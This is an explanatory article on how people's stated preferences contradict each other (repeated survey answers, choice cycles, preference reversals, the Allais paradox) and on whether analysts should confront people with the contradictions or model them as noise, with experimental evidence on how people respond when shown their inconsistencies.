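# Contradictory answers in preference elicitation: asking the person to resolve them or fitting a model that treats them as noise

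## How stated preferences come to contradict each other

Preference elicitation means asking people questions, or offering them choices, to learn what they want. Economists use it to measure attitudes to risk, financial advisers to choose investments for a client, and AI developers to learn which of two language model answers people prefer. The person whose preferences are elicited is called the principal, because someone or something will later use her answers to act on her behalf.

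People's stated preferences often contradict each other. A set of answers is contradictory if no single ranking of the options could produce it, or if it breaks a stated axiom, a rule that theorists expect consistent preferences to follow. People contradict themselves in at least four ways. They answer the same question differently on two occasions, they choose in a cycle (A over B, B over C, but C over A), they reverse their ranking when the method of asking changes, or they make a choice that breaks a principle they accept. The difference matters because an account of error that suits one kind of contradiction can fail badly on another.

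### The same question, a different answer

A person may choose a bond fund over a share fund on Monday and reverse that choice on Thursday, though neither the funds nor her circumstances have changed. Survey researchers have known about this problem for at least 75 years. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked the same respondents identical two-option questions moments apart, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of respondents changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if they answered at random. Respondents do not seem to notice the repetition, since none of the 9,472 people in earlier surveys of the same design mentioned it. Online panels do not seem to explain the rate, since Jenke and King calculate bounds of 11% to 33% for a question about voting in 1948.

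Choices between gambles are about as unstable. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, put average consistency in risky choice at about 75–85%. They take the figure from Hey (2001), *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, in which subjects made the same set of decisions five times. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, report 89.8% for Hey's data, but they count only repeats in adjacent rounds. Their own two experiments gave figures within Chen and Liu's range. In one, 155 people went through 47 pairs of gambles four times in one sitting and repeated their choice 80.7% of the time. In the other, 28 people went through 72 pairs twelve times over three days and repeated their choice 76.0% of the time. Both figures exclude the few participants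 who failed an attention check, so consistency in the full sample would probably be a little lower.

The inconsistency is partly predictable. Spicer and colleagues found that people repeated their choices more often when the two gambles differed more in expected value (the average payoff over many plays), and less often when more time had passed. Showing the gambles in the same order each time made no difference. Choices also grew steadier with practice, but in the first experiment people moved away from the gamble with the higher expected value and towards a simpler rule of taking whichever gamble was less likely to produce the worst outcome. A steady answer may therefore be a habit picked up during the task rather than a true preference that emerges as random error wears off. Hey had already found that the noise died away with repetition for some subjects and stayed high for others.

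Suppose a person has a true preference in every pair and reports the wrong one with a fixed probability *e*, independently each time. If she is asked about the same pair twice, she gives the same answer with probability 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*), because she must be right both times or wrong both times. If she answers consistently 80% of the time, *e* is about 11%.

### Circles

Transitivity is the axiom that a person who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. If the person prefers C to A instead, the three options can't be ranked, because whichever one is placed first, the person prefers another to it.

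Sensible-looking rules can lead to contradictory preferences. Suppose a tenant is choosing between three flats. Flat A has the lowest rent, the middling commute and the least light. Flat B has the middling rent, the longest commute and the most light. Flat C has the highest rent, the shortest commute and a middling amount of light. If she compares them two at a time and takes whichever is better on more counts, she will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A every time, even if she makes no mistakes.

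Slips can produce circles too. If the tenant has a consistent ranking but misreports each of the three comparisons with probability *e*, she ends up in a circle with probability *e*(1 − *e*). If she gives the same answer 80% of the time when a question is repeated, that is one set of three in ten. The real figure should be somewhat lower, because errors are rarer between options that lie far apart, such as the best and the worst of three. Still, it is hard to tell from a single circle whether a person holds circular preferences or answered carelessly once.

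### Two ways of asking, two rankings

A person can also answer each of two questions the same way every time, yet the two answers can contradict each other. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) set out to produce such contradictions with pairs of bets that had nearly equal expected value. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1, for an expected value of $3.95. It is known as the P bet, for its high probability of winning. The long shot, known as the $ bet, offered a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2, for an expected value of $3.94.

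In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who puts a definite value on each bet should ask more for the one they chose. But 127 of the 173 students (73%) priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet. Students rarely chose the long shot and then asked more for the safer bet, and 144 never did. Indifference does not explain the pattern, because students rated how strongly they preferred each chosen bet, and the ratings were as high for choices they later contradicted as for the others.

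Those students only imagined playing, but in another experiment Lichtenstein and Slovic had 14 men play the bets on a roulette wheel for real winnings. They tested the men one at a time and explained at length why it was in their interest to state honest prices. Each man chose between the bets and priced them three times, and was reminded of his earlier answers before the last round. Six men still priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five more did so some of the time.

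One student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed afterwards had chosen the safer bet over the long shot in all three rounds. Yet he had priced the safer bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and then 550. Answers like his expose a person to what economists call a money pump. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer bet he says he prefers, and buy that bet back for 400. He would end up with neither bet and 150 fewer points, and by his own answers he should be willing to make the same trades again.

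Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether unreliable answers alone could account for the reversals. Let *p* be the probability that a person truly prefers the safer bet, the same whether he is choosing or pricing. Let *r* be the chance that he misreports when choosing, and *s* the chance that he misreports when pricing. His two answers disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which can happen in two ways:

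- He chooses the safer bet and prices the long shot higher with probability *p*(1 − *r*)*s* + (1 − *p*)*r*(1 − *s*).
- He chooses the long shot and prices the safer bet higher with probability *pr*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*s*.

In the first experiment these two mismatches made up 42.5% and 3.1% of the answers. To fit those figures exactly, *p*(1 − *p*) would have to equal 0.295, which is impossible because the product never exceeds 0.25. The model comes closest at *p* = ½, where the two mismatches should be equally common whatever the error rates, so this model fails. A model in which people err more, and upwards, when they price long shots could fit the data, but an error that is always in the same direction is a bias in the method of asking.

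Lichtenstein and Slovic offered an explanation of this sort. A person who has to name a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. A person choosing between two bets has no such starting point. A further experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this explanation. The size of the prizes affected people's prices but not their choices, while the size of the losses affected only their choices. People in this experiment stated buying prices, which tend to be lower than selling prices, and reversals were also less frequent.

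Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference* that David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments in 1979 to discredit preference reversals, with better incentives and with economists in charge, but still found them. Others eventually eliminated reversals in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic also reports a 1990 study he ran with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which tested whether reversals arise because preferences are circular or because people violate procedure invariance, the assumption that equivalent methods of asking should yield the same ranking. Only 10% of the reversals involved circular preferences. In nearly two-thirds of all cases, the main cause was that people had overpriced the long shot. When offered a choice between the bet and the price they had named for it, they took the money.

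### Breaking a principle one accepts

According to the sure-thing principle, a person's choice should not depend on outcomes that are the same whichever option she chooses. For example, if two job offers include the same pension, the pension should not affect which one she accepts. Most people agree with this principle, but many then make choices that violate it.

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the standard example. Varian, in *The Allais paradox*, gives its four gambles as two separate choices. The first is between A, a certain 1 million, and B, a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between C, an 11% chance of 1 million and otherwise nothing, and D, a 10% chance of 5 million and otherwise nothing. The structure is easier to see if a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the outcome:

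| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so under the principle the chooser should ignore that column. Without that column, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Weber, in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, describes the second pair as the first with a common 89% chance of $1 million removed.

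The same clash appears in the algebra of expected utility, the theory that people weight the value *u* of each outcome by its probability. Preferring A to B means that *u*(1) is greater than 0.10*u*(5) + 0.89*u*(1) + 0.01*u*(0), which simplifies to 0.11*u*(1) being greater than 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0). Preferring D to C means that 0.10*u*(5) + 0.90*u*(0) is greater than 0.11*u*(1) + 0.89*u*(0), which simplifies to 0.11*u*(1) being less than 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0), so no values of *u* fit both preferences.

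Unlike the tenant with her three flats, someone who picks A and D can have a complete ranking of the options, such as A first, then B, D and C. Her choices contradict each other only if she also accepts the sure-thing principle, which she may reject on reflection. Allais thought the pattern reasonable. The American statistician Leonard Savage had built his theory of decision on the principle, but he violated it when Allais presented him with such gambles in 1952. He later revised his choices. Mongin (2017) traces to Allais the idea that experiments could help settle what counts as rational, and describes a few studies in the 1970s that asked subjects for the reasons for their choices.

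### Asking again, or modelling the error

An analyst who finds a contradiction can use confrontation, which means showing the principal the answers that clash and inviting her to revise them, with or without an argument for one side. The method assumes that she can tell which answer was wrong. That is plausible with the two funds, since she may see at once that she misread the question on Thursday. It is less plausible for the student who gave the same pair of incompatible answers three times, with his earlier answers read back to him, and someone who chose A and D may have made no mistake.

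Researchers have no agreed test for checking a person's verdict on her own answers. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of finding risky choices that a person could improve on. One documents specific misconceptions, another measures how confident people are in a choice, and the third looks for the same pattern of behaviour in a related task where it is objectively a mistake. The three methods identified different choices.

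The alternative is to leave the answers as they are and fit a noise model, which treats them as one consistent preference plus random error. In the version Chen and Liu use, each gamble has a true expected utility for the person. Each time she answers, a random error is added to each gamble's utility, and she picks the gamble with the larger total. The analyst then looks for the utilities that make the observed answers most probable. With the error distribution Chen and Liu assume, the choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model. AI developers also use this model to fit a reward model, a function that scores an AI system's outputs, to human comparisons.

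The analyst can fit such a model without asking the principal anything more, but must assume that her errors are as likely to favour one option as the other, and that they are rarer when the options are far apart in value. The repeat-choice experiments support the second assumption. Preference reversals violate the first, because people tend to overprice the long shot, and collecting more prices from the same people would only make the analyst surer of the wrong ranking. Chen and Liu concede that their estimates may be less accurate if they assume the wrong kind of error, and that many people's preferences may shift with circumstances, which their model does not allow.

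Both methods also assume that the person has a preference, which their answers can report correctly or incorrectly. For repeated survey questions, the evidence for this assumption is fairly good. Jenke and King found that instability barely fell when respondents had fixed knowledge of their own preferences and the questions were well made, and they attribute much of it to randomness in how people respond. Slovic draws a different lesson from preference reversals. He argues that people often construct a preference while answering. If so, a student who had never priced a bet before had no price in mind to misreport, and neither a second interview nor a fitted curve could recover one.

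## How decision analysts reconcile contradictions with their clients

Decision analysts routinely show clients where their answers contradict each other. They help clients, such as hospital managers or government agencies, make hard choices by building a numerical model of each choice. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, divides the work into four steps: structuring the problem, assigning probabilities to what might happen, putting numbers on the client's preferences, and calculating which option scores best. Keeney considers the third step the weakest when the client has several competing objectives. Only the client can supply the numbers for that step, and the client's answers often contradict each other.

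### Asking more than the model needs

To find a contradiction, the analyst has to ask for more answers than the model needs. If a client says how much worse A is than B, and how much worse B is than C, her comparison of A with C follows by arithmetic. The analyst asks for it anyway and checks it against the implied figure. If the two differ, the analyst shows her the mismatch, discusses its source with her, lets her change whichever answers she likes, and checks again.

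Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, describe a US government agency that had to decide which nuclear waste sites to accept. The agency wanted a utility function, a formula for scoring outcomes, that would represent the nation's values about cost and about different kinds of radiation harm. To build it, analysts questioned several people, including a senior official of the agency. He considered one death as bad as 20 cases of sterility, and the birth of one "sub-normal" child (the wording of the time) as bad as two deaths. These answers imply that one such birth is as bad as 40 cases of sterility, but when he compared the two directly, he said it was as bad as 1.1 cases.

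Changing any one of the three answers would have made them consistent, but each change would have led to a very different result. If he had kept the first two, one such birth would count as much as 40 cases of sterility. If he had kept the second and third, a case of sterility would be nearly twice as bad as a death. If he had kept the first and third, one death would be as bad as about 18 such births.

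The official had been thinking about two different aspects of sterility. When he compared it with death, he considered its effects on society, such as slower population growth, and it seemed fairly mild. When he compared it with the birth of an impaired child, he thought of the anguish it causes a person. Neither answer was a slip, and no calculation could have revealed why they conflicted. Once he understood the reason, he counted both aspects in every comparison. Brown and Lindley report that he reached a consistent set of answers "fairly painlessly", though they do not give his revised figures.

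The classic statement of the method is in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, a 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. Baron, Wu and colleagues (2001) quote the central passage in *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility*. Keeney and Raiffa tell the analyst to point out any discrepancy to the client and repeat parts of the questioning until her preferences are consistent. They concede that if she held strong, fixed views on every question and those views conflicted, "we would be in a mess". But they write that clients usually feel less sure of some answers than of others, so the analyst can usually reach a consistent set without violating any strongly held view.

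According to Brown and Lindley, sensible people who notice that their judgments conflict first look for plain errors, then work out which changes would make their answers consistent, and then adjust the answers they are most willing to change. The bigger the conflict, the less firmly they tend to hold the result, and the more they want to approach the question from another direction.

Analysts also check the assumptions behind the formula. In his doctoral research, Keeney assessed the preferences of the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. She had to balance the risk of running short of blood that doctors requested against the risk of letting blood go out of date. Keeney wanted to use a simple formula that combines a separate score for each problem. The formula is valid only if her attitude to a gamble over shortages does not depend on how much blood is going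 out of date, and vice versa. An analyst can test this by asking what guaranteed level of shortage she would find as bad as a 50–50 gamble between a low and a high level, first when little blood is going out of date and then when a lot is. If her answer changes, the formula does not fit her preferences. Keeney verified the assumption with the nurse before he used the formula.

Analysts can also check the finished formula against new choices. Keeney describes a study in which Yntema and Klem built, for each of 20 US Air Force pilots, a formula that scored the safety of a landing by cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. They then showed each pilot 40 pairs of landing situations, asked which he preferred in each pair, and compared his choices with those the formula implied. They judged the match satisfactory.

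### Shortcuts that hide a contradiction

Brown and Lindley criticise two shortcuts that analysts commonly take. The first is to ask only the minimum number of questions. Analysts often use a decision tree, a diagram that branches into the options, the chance events that might follow and the final outcomes. The client gives a probability for each event and a utility for each outcome, and the analyst calculates which option is best. If the analyst asks nothing else, no two answers bear on the same point, so the client may look consistent only because she had no chance to contradict herself. Brown and Lindley call this approach naive but "by no means rare". Analysts have an incentive to use it because extra questions take time, and Keeney lists a minimal number of questions among the qualities of an ideal formula.

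The second shortcut is to accept the decision tree's result over the client's own choice. Suppose the owner of a small firm has to decide whether to settle a lawsuit or go to court. She rates winning at 100, losing at 0 and settling at 50, and puts her chance of winning at 60%. Going to court then has an expected utility of 60, compared with 50 for settling, but when the analyst asks her directly, she says she would rather settle. She could resolve the contradiction by changing that choice, rating settling above 60, or putting her chance of winning below 50%. An analyst who simply tells her to go to court assumes that her direct choice is the mistake.

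Brown and Lindley accept that some answers deserve more trust than others, for instance because the client is used to making judgments of that kind. But they reject the assumption that answers inside a more complex model always deserve more trust, and the practice of discarding the other answers. They admit that they taught the subject this way themselves at business schools in the early 1960s. Defenders of the practice used to argue that people can't do probability theory in their heads. Brown and Lindley reply that the calculation may need answers to unfamiliar hypothetical questions, which people can also get wrong. Someone who has made many overall judgments of the same kind, and seen how they turned out, may do better by judging directly.

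Brown had met the same problem with estimates of fact, rather than preferences, while helping an official of the Federal Energy Administration prepare estimates of energy demand for Congress. The team had up to a dozen ways of estimating any one figure, and the results sometimes differed by a factor of three or more. Past practice had often been to present whichever estimate seemed best and suppress the others. Brown's firm had sometimes averaged them instead, giving more weight to the more precise ones, but it ignored how far apart the estimates were when it calculated the average's margin of error. If one method gives 2 billion kilowatt-hours, plus or minus 20%, and another gives 4 billion, plus or minus 40%, the two ranges barely touch. Yet the weighted average is about 2.1 billion, with a margin slightly narrower than that of either estimate.

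Many analysts leave the client to resolve her own contradictions. They tell her, for example, that her probabilities do not add up to one, and ask her to come back when they do. Brown and Lindley did not object to this in principle, but they pointed out that it gives no reason to think the new answers are better than the old ones. Leonard Savage had acknowledged the same gap in his own theory, writing that if his beliefs conflict, "logic insists that I amend them, without telling me how to do so". Lindley had once declared that "coherence is all!", but he and Brown now suspected that coherence was not enough.

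They looked for a principle for choosing the best way to reconcile a set of answers. A least-squares fit, which minimizes the sum of the squared changes to the answers, would produce a consistent set but ignore things the client knows and would want to take into account. They preferred to ask her how likely each answer was to shift if she thought about it further, and to change the least stable answers most. They acknowledge the problem that her judgments about her own answers can contradict each other too. They were unwilling to conclude that every consistent set is as good as any other, since decision analysis would then have no value, and they note that they made their living from it.

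### Putting a number on the clash

The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book, includes extra questions by design. The survey *Preference Programming* lists it among the widely used methods for choices with competing objectives. The client compares every pair of items and says how many times more important or preferable one is than the other. The analyst needs only *n* − 1 well-chosen comparisons to find the relative weights of *n* items, but the client makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2. For seven items, that is 21 comparisons instead of six.

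The analyst puts the answers in a square table, or matrix, with a row and a column for each item. If A is 2 times B, the entry in row A and column B is 2, and the entry in row B and column A is ½. The analyst then calculates the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some column of weights, when multiplied by the matrix, comes out as the same weights times λ. If the answers are perfectly consistent, the largest eigenvalue equals *n*. Any contradiction pushes it higher. The consistency index measures the excess:

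CI = (λ − *n*)/(*n* − 1)

The analyst divides CI by a random index, RI, the average CI of matrices of the same size filled in at random, to get the consistency ratio, CR = CI/RI. By convention, the analyst asks the client to revise her answers if the ratio is above 0.10, meaning they are more than a tenth as inconsistent as random ones.

Suppose a client says that A is 2 times as important as B and B is 3 times as important as C, but that A is only 2 times as important as C. Her first two answers imply that A is 6 times as important as C, which is 3 times what she said. With three items, the largest eigenvalue of the comparison matrix depends only on this factor of 3. It is 1 + ∛3 + 1/∛3, or about 3.136, so the consistency index is 0.136/2, or 0.068. Dividing this by 0.58, the random index for three items, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.12. That is above the usual limit of 0.1, so the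 analyst asks her to reconsider. If she raises her last answer from 2 to 3, the ratio falls to about 0.05 and she passes, although her other answers still imply that A is 6 times as important as C.

She could have revised her answers in other ways. The table shows the weights each set of answers gives the three items.

| A to B | B to C | A to C | Consistency ratio | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
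|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 (original) | 0.12 | 48% | 35% | 17% |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 53% | 33% | 14% |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| ⅔ | 3 | 2 | 0 | 33% | 50% | 17% |

The last three rows are perfectly consistent and each changes only one of her original answers, but in the last row B overtakes A. The ratio can't show which row describes what she wants, because it measures only how well her answers agree with each other. A client who misunderstood every question in the same way could still get a perfect score of zero.

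### Training people to be consistent

Health economists have a practical reason to worry about answers that are consistent but wrong. They ask people how bad various illnesses are so that health services can compare the benefits of different treatments. Baron and colleagues studied three ways of asking:

- On an analogue scale, people mark how bad a condition is on a line from 0 (normal health) to 100 (a much worse condition, or death).
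- In magnitude estimation, they say how many times worse one condition is than another.
- In a person trade-off, they say how many people with a milder condition doctors would have to cure to do as much good as curing 10 people with a worse one.

The analogue scale produced fewer contradictions than the person trade-off, but its ratings were probably too high. In an earlier study that Baron and colleagues cite, people using the scale rated a harmless, pea-sized cyst on the hand at 8, which would make it about a twelfth as bad as death.

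In their first experiment, 20 people, mostly students, gave magnitude estimates of how bad combinations of blindness and deafness would be. On average, they rated blindness in one eye 0.138 times as bad as total blindness, and total blindness 0.174 times as bad as being both blind and deaf. Multiplying these ratios makes blindness in one eye about 0.024 times as bad as being both blind and deaf, but the direct comparison gave 0.106, more than four times as much.

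Answers on the analogue scale were also contradictory. Nineteen of the 20 thought that going from blindness to blindness and deafness was worse than losing a single sense in normal health. On a scale where being both blind and deaf is 100, they should therefore have rated blindness below 50, but 19 rated it at 50 or more. They had answered the question about the two losses just beforehand and had been told to keep their ratings consistent with that answer. The extra question alone did not help, because nobody had pointed out the contradiction.

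In the second experiment, an interviewer did point out the inconsistencies. Twenty-two people answered analogue-scale and person trade-off questions. After each task, the interviewer worked out what some of their answers implied for the others, explained that an insurer would not know which figure to use, and asked whether they could make their numbers consistent and still express their true opinions. Almost everyone was willing to try, though not everyone succeeded. On a logarithmic measure where zero means perfect consistency, average inconsistency fell from 0.29 to 0.07 for the analogue scale and from 1.06 to 0.46 for the person trade-off.

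People who have just heard that their inconsistency is a problem may change their numbers just to oblige. Baron and colleagues therefore checked whether the two methods also came to agree more closely with each other, which no one had asked participants to make them do. The average gap between the methods fell only slightly, from 0.187 to 0.151 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of that improvement seems to have come from people lowering their analogue-scale ratings, possibly because the interviewer had asked them to compare the sizes of the two losses. The training in multiplying ratios apparently did not contribute.

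The third experiment tested whether training in one method carries over to another. Sixty students first used both the analogue scale and magnitude estimation. Twenty then went through a consistency check on their analogue-scale answers, 20 went through one on their magnitude estimates, and 20 had no check. Everyone then used both methods again on different health conditions. Those who had begun with paralysis moved on to blindness and deafness, and the others did the reverse, so nobody could repeat a corrected answer. The table gives average inconsistency before and after, with zero again meaning perfect consistency.

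| Group | Analogue scale | Magnitude estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Check on analogue scale | 0.257 → 0.108 | 0.488 → 0.357 |
| Check on magnitude estimation | 0.188 → 0.153 | 0.520 → 0.143 |
| No check | 0.216 → 0.242 | 0.477 → 0.604 |

Both trained groups became much more consistent in the method they had checked. They also improved somewhat in the other method, and across the two groups this improvement was significantly greater than the change in the untrained group (*p* = 0.03). The evidence for this carry-over is weaker than for the direct effect, because the carry-over was not significant for magnitude estimation alone and part of the difference came from the untrained group becoming less consistent.

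Baron and colleagues suggest that people have an internal scale of how bad conditions are, that the questions distort it, and that training removes some of the distortion. But they assume that such a scale exists, and they do not know whether training improves judgment when people can't run the check themselves. The students may have learned only that the third answer should be the product of the first two, a rule they could apply to either method without thinking any harder about what it is like to be blind.

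Anderson and Clemen, in *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* (2013), argue that clients make errors partly because the analyst's methods are unfamiliar to them. They therefore train the client before she works on her own problem. First, she is given a set of values and applies them in exercises unrelated to her decision, so she can learn to think about trade-offs in numbers without having to work out what she wants. Next, she uses the same techniques on a decision she knows well. Finally, she turns to the problem that brought her to the analyst.

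Anderson and Clemen tried the procedure with two managers of oyster habitats. They wanted to prevent the prominence effect, in which people choosing between options give the most important attribute more weight than their own stated trade-offs justify. The managers' final weights appeared to be free of it. This result is encouraging, but a trial with two people can show only that the procedure is workable, and Anderson and Clemen present it as an initial step.

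### Knowing when to stop

An analyst can always think of another question, so checking could go on indefinitely. Drawing on more than 50 years of practice, Phillips (2025) argues in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* that a model need only be "requisite", meaning sufficient in form and content to resolve the problem. He suggests stopping when the people building the model have stopped having new intuitions about the problem and the person responsible for the decision no longer feels uneasy about what to do.

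One of Phillips's early clients was the managing director of a British manufacturer who wanted to make the firm's best-selling product safer. It had nearly killed a user, and he feared the government might ban it. But it brought in 70% of the firm's revenue, and over 11 months the board had rejected every proposal to change the design. Phillips interviewed the managers and drew up a decision tree. When the director saw it, he remembered that an earlier product launch had gone badly, so Phillips added a branch for that risk. A new intuition like this shows, by Phillips's first test, that a model isn't finished.

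Board members disagreed about several probabilities and financial figures, so at the next meeting they tried the alternative values in the model. The old design came out ahead only if three figures changed at once, and no member believed all three changes. The board approved the new design at that meeting without agreeing on every number. These disagreements were between people, but an analyst can treat one client's contradictory answers the same way. If the same option wins whichever answer the analyst uses, the client can decide without resolving the contradiction.

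Phillips took his second sign from work with Robb Wilmot, then head of International Computers Ltd, who had £200 million to spend on developing alternatives to mainframes. A few days after his team had agreed on a model, Wilmot came to see Phillips to try different assumptions. He disliked the first result, so he went back to the original model and tried other changes. Suddenly he told Phillips to close the computer because he knew what to do.

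A client's relief is a doubtful test, though. She may dislike a result because the model leaves out something she cares about, and then she is right to change the model. But she may also keep changing the assumptions until the model recommends what she wanted all along, and she could feel just as relieved. Phillips does not think a model should supply a right answer, and he still does not know what Wilmot decided.

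## What people do when shown their contradictions

Since the 1960s, economists and psychologists have tested how often people give up a contradiction once they have seen it, mostly using choices between gambles. Their results conflict. In some experiments, people mostly changed their choices to fit the axiom they had broken, while in others they mostly kept their original choices. In one experiment, about as many people started breaking an axiom as stopped.

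### Arguing with people about their choices

In the pioneering experiment, in 1968, MacCrimmon gave people choices designed to tempt them into violating several axioms, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, count it among the experiments in which people often revised their choices to fit the axioms. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, cite it as early evidence that people want to correct violations of transitivity. But they point out that the early experiments had small samples and weak or no incentives, and that the experimenter often guided the revision. People may change their answers out of embarrassment when an expert on decisions tells them that those answers conflict.

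In 1974 Slovic and Tversky used prepared arguments instead of conversation. Their 29 subjects made hypothetical choices between gambles like those of Allais, and in similar problems with unknown odds. They then read an argument against their choices and answered again. Few changed their minds, and breaking the sure-thing principle remained the most common pattern in the Allais problem. Many economists took this as evidence that people who break the principle do so deliberately, but a small study of hypothetical choices is weak evidence for that.

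Experimenters at the University of Osnabrück in Germany later repeated the test with 147 people and real money. Subjects joined an online meeting and chose one gamble from each of 30 pairs, knowing that a computer would pick one of their choices at random and pay it out. They earned €13.05 on average, including €5 for taking part. Two of the pairs tested the sure-thing principle. Each gamble paid according to a ticket numbered 1 to 100, and within each of these pairs, tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever gamble the subject chose.

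Subjects then saw their two choices again beside an argument for choosing differently. Those who had broken the principle read an argument for following it, and those who had followed it read an argument for the pattern Allais defended. They were told they did not have to agree. They then made both choices again, for money.

| Before the argument | Then followed the principle | Then chose the Allais pattern | Then chose the reverse pattern |
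|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the principle (87) | 54 | 31 | 2 |
| Broke the principle (60) | 32 | 19 | 9 |

About 41% of subjects violated the principle both before the arguments (60 people) and after (61). But 32 of the original 60 violators switched to complying, and 33 of the 87 compliers switched to violating, 31 of them in the Allais pattern. Before the arguments, subjects had broken the principle in both directions about equally often, as they might if they were answering carelessly. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violators showed the Allais pattern and 11 showed the reverse. The arguments seem to have removed many violations that nobody has found a reason for and produced new ones of the kind Allais had defended.

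The arguments could have caused some of this imbalance, because no subject read a case for the reverse pattern. There was also no comparison group that chose again without reading any arguments. If people repeat a choice between gambles about 80% of the time, roughly a third of subjects would have switched between complying and violating even without an argument. But random switching can't easily explain why 31 compliers switched to the Allais pattern and only two to the reverse.

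The experimenters also considered whether subjects were just obeying. They note that 53% of the people who read the argument for the principle switched, compared with 36% of those who read the argument for the Allais pattern, whereas obedient subjects should have followed both equally. This is weak evidence against obedience, since people who had broken the principle may have been less sure of their choices to begin with. In another experiment at the same university, subjects who read both arguments were about as likely to switch as those who read only one.

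### Letting people choose the rule first

Nielsen and Rehbeck had people choose the rules themselves, so that any later conflict would be between two of their own decisions. The 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, spent about an hour on the experiment and earned about $14 each, including $7 for turning up. It covered six axioms:

- **Irrelevant alternatives:** someone who picks A from a set of A, B and C should also pick A when only A and B are on offer.
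- **Dominance** (in full, first-order stochastic dominance): if one gamble offers at least as good a chance as another of beating every amount, and a better chance of beating some, people should choose it.
- **Transitivity:** people should not choose in a circle.
- **Independence:** someone who picks A over B should also pick a lottery between A and C over a lottery between B and C with the same odds.
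- **Branch independence:** if two gambles share a part, swapping that part for something else in both should not change the choice. The Allais pattern breaks this rule.
- **Consistency:** someone who picks A over B should do so every time.

Subjects saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown gambles with prizes of up to $30. They decided whether to have the experimenters apply the rule for them or to make the choice themselves. For example, suppose transitivity was selected for payment and a subject picked A over B and B over C. If she had accepted the rule, she automatically received A rather than C. Otherwise, she chose between A and C herself. Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in six meaningless rules and six "control axioms", each the opposite of a real one. Under the control version of transitivity, someone who picks A over B and B over C should pick C over A.

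Next, subjects made 33 choices, most of them modelled on gambles that had led people to break the axioms in earlier experiments. One pair, which Nielsen and Rehbeck list in their appendix, tested dominance:

| Gamble | Lowest prize | Middle prize | Highest prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% chance of $1.25 | 5% chance of $9 | 85% chance of $9.75 |
| B | 5% chance of $1.25 | 5% chance of $1.50 | 90% chance of $9.75 |

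If one of 100 numbered tickets decides the outcome and each gamble's prizes are assigned to the tickets from lowest to highest, B never pays less than A. It pays 25 cents more on tickets 6 to 10, 75 cents more on tickets 11 to 15, and the same on all the others. Someone who compares the gambles column by column may still take A, because $9 looks much better than $1.50. Of the subjects who had accepted the dominance rule, 59 chose A.

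In the last stage, subjects saw every conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. They read a neutrally worded explanation that following the rule would have led to a different choice. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict unresolved, and any of these decisions could determine their pay.

In the table below, the violation rate is the share of people who broke an axiom at least once after accepting it. The last four columns show what they did about each violation.

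| Axiom | Accepted it | Broke it | Number of violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 38% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| Dominance | 90% | 85% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 1% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 43% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence | 83% | 75% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
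| Branch independence | 82% | 24% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 5% |
| Consistency | 85% | 46% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| All six | about 85% | n/a | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |

Subjects who had accepted an axiom broke it in 30% of the relevant questions, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. When their choices conflicted with an axiom they had accepted, subjects changed their choices in 47% of cases and dropped the axiom in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that these subjects had often chosen wrongly by their own standards.

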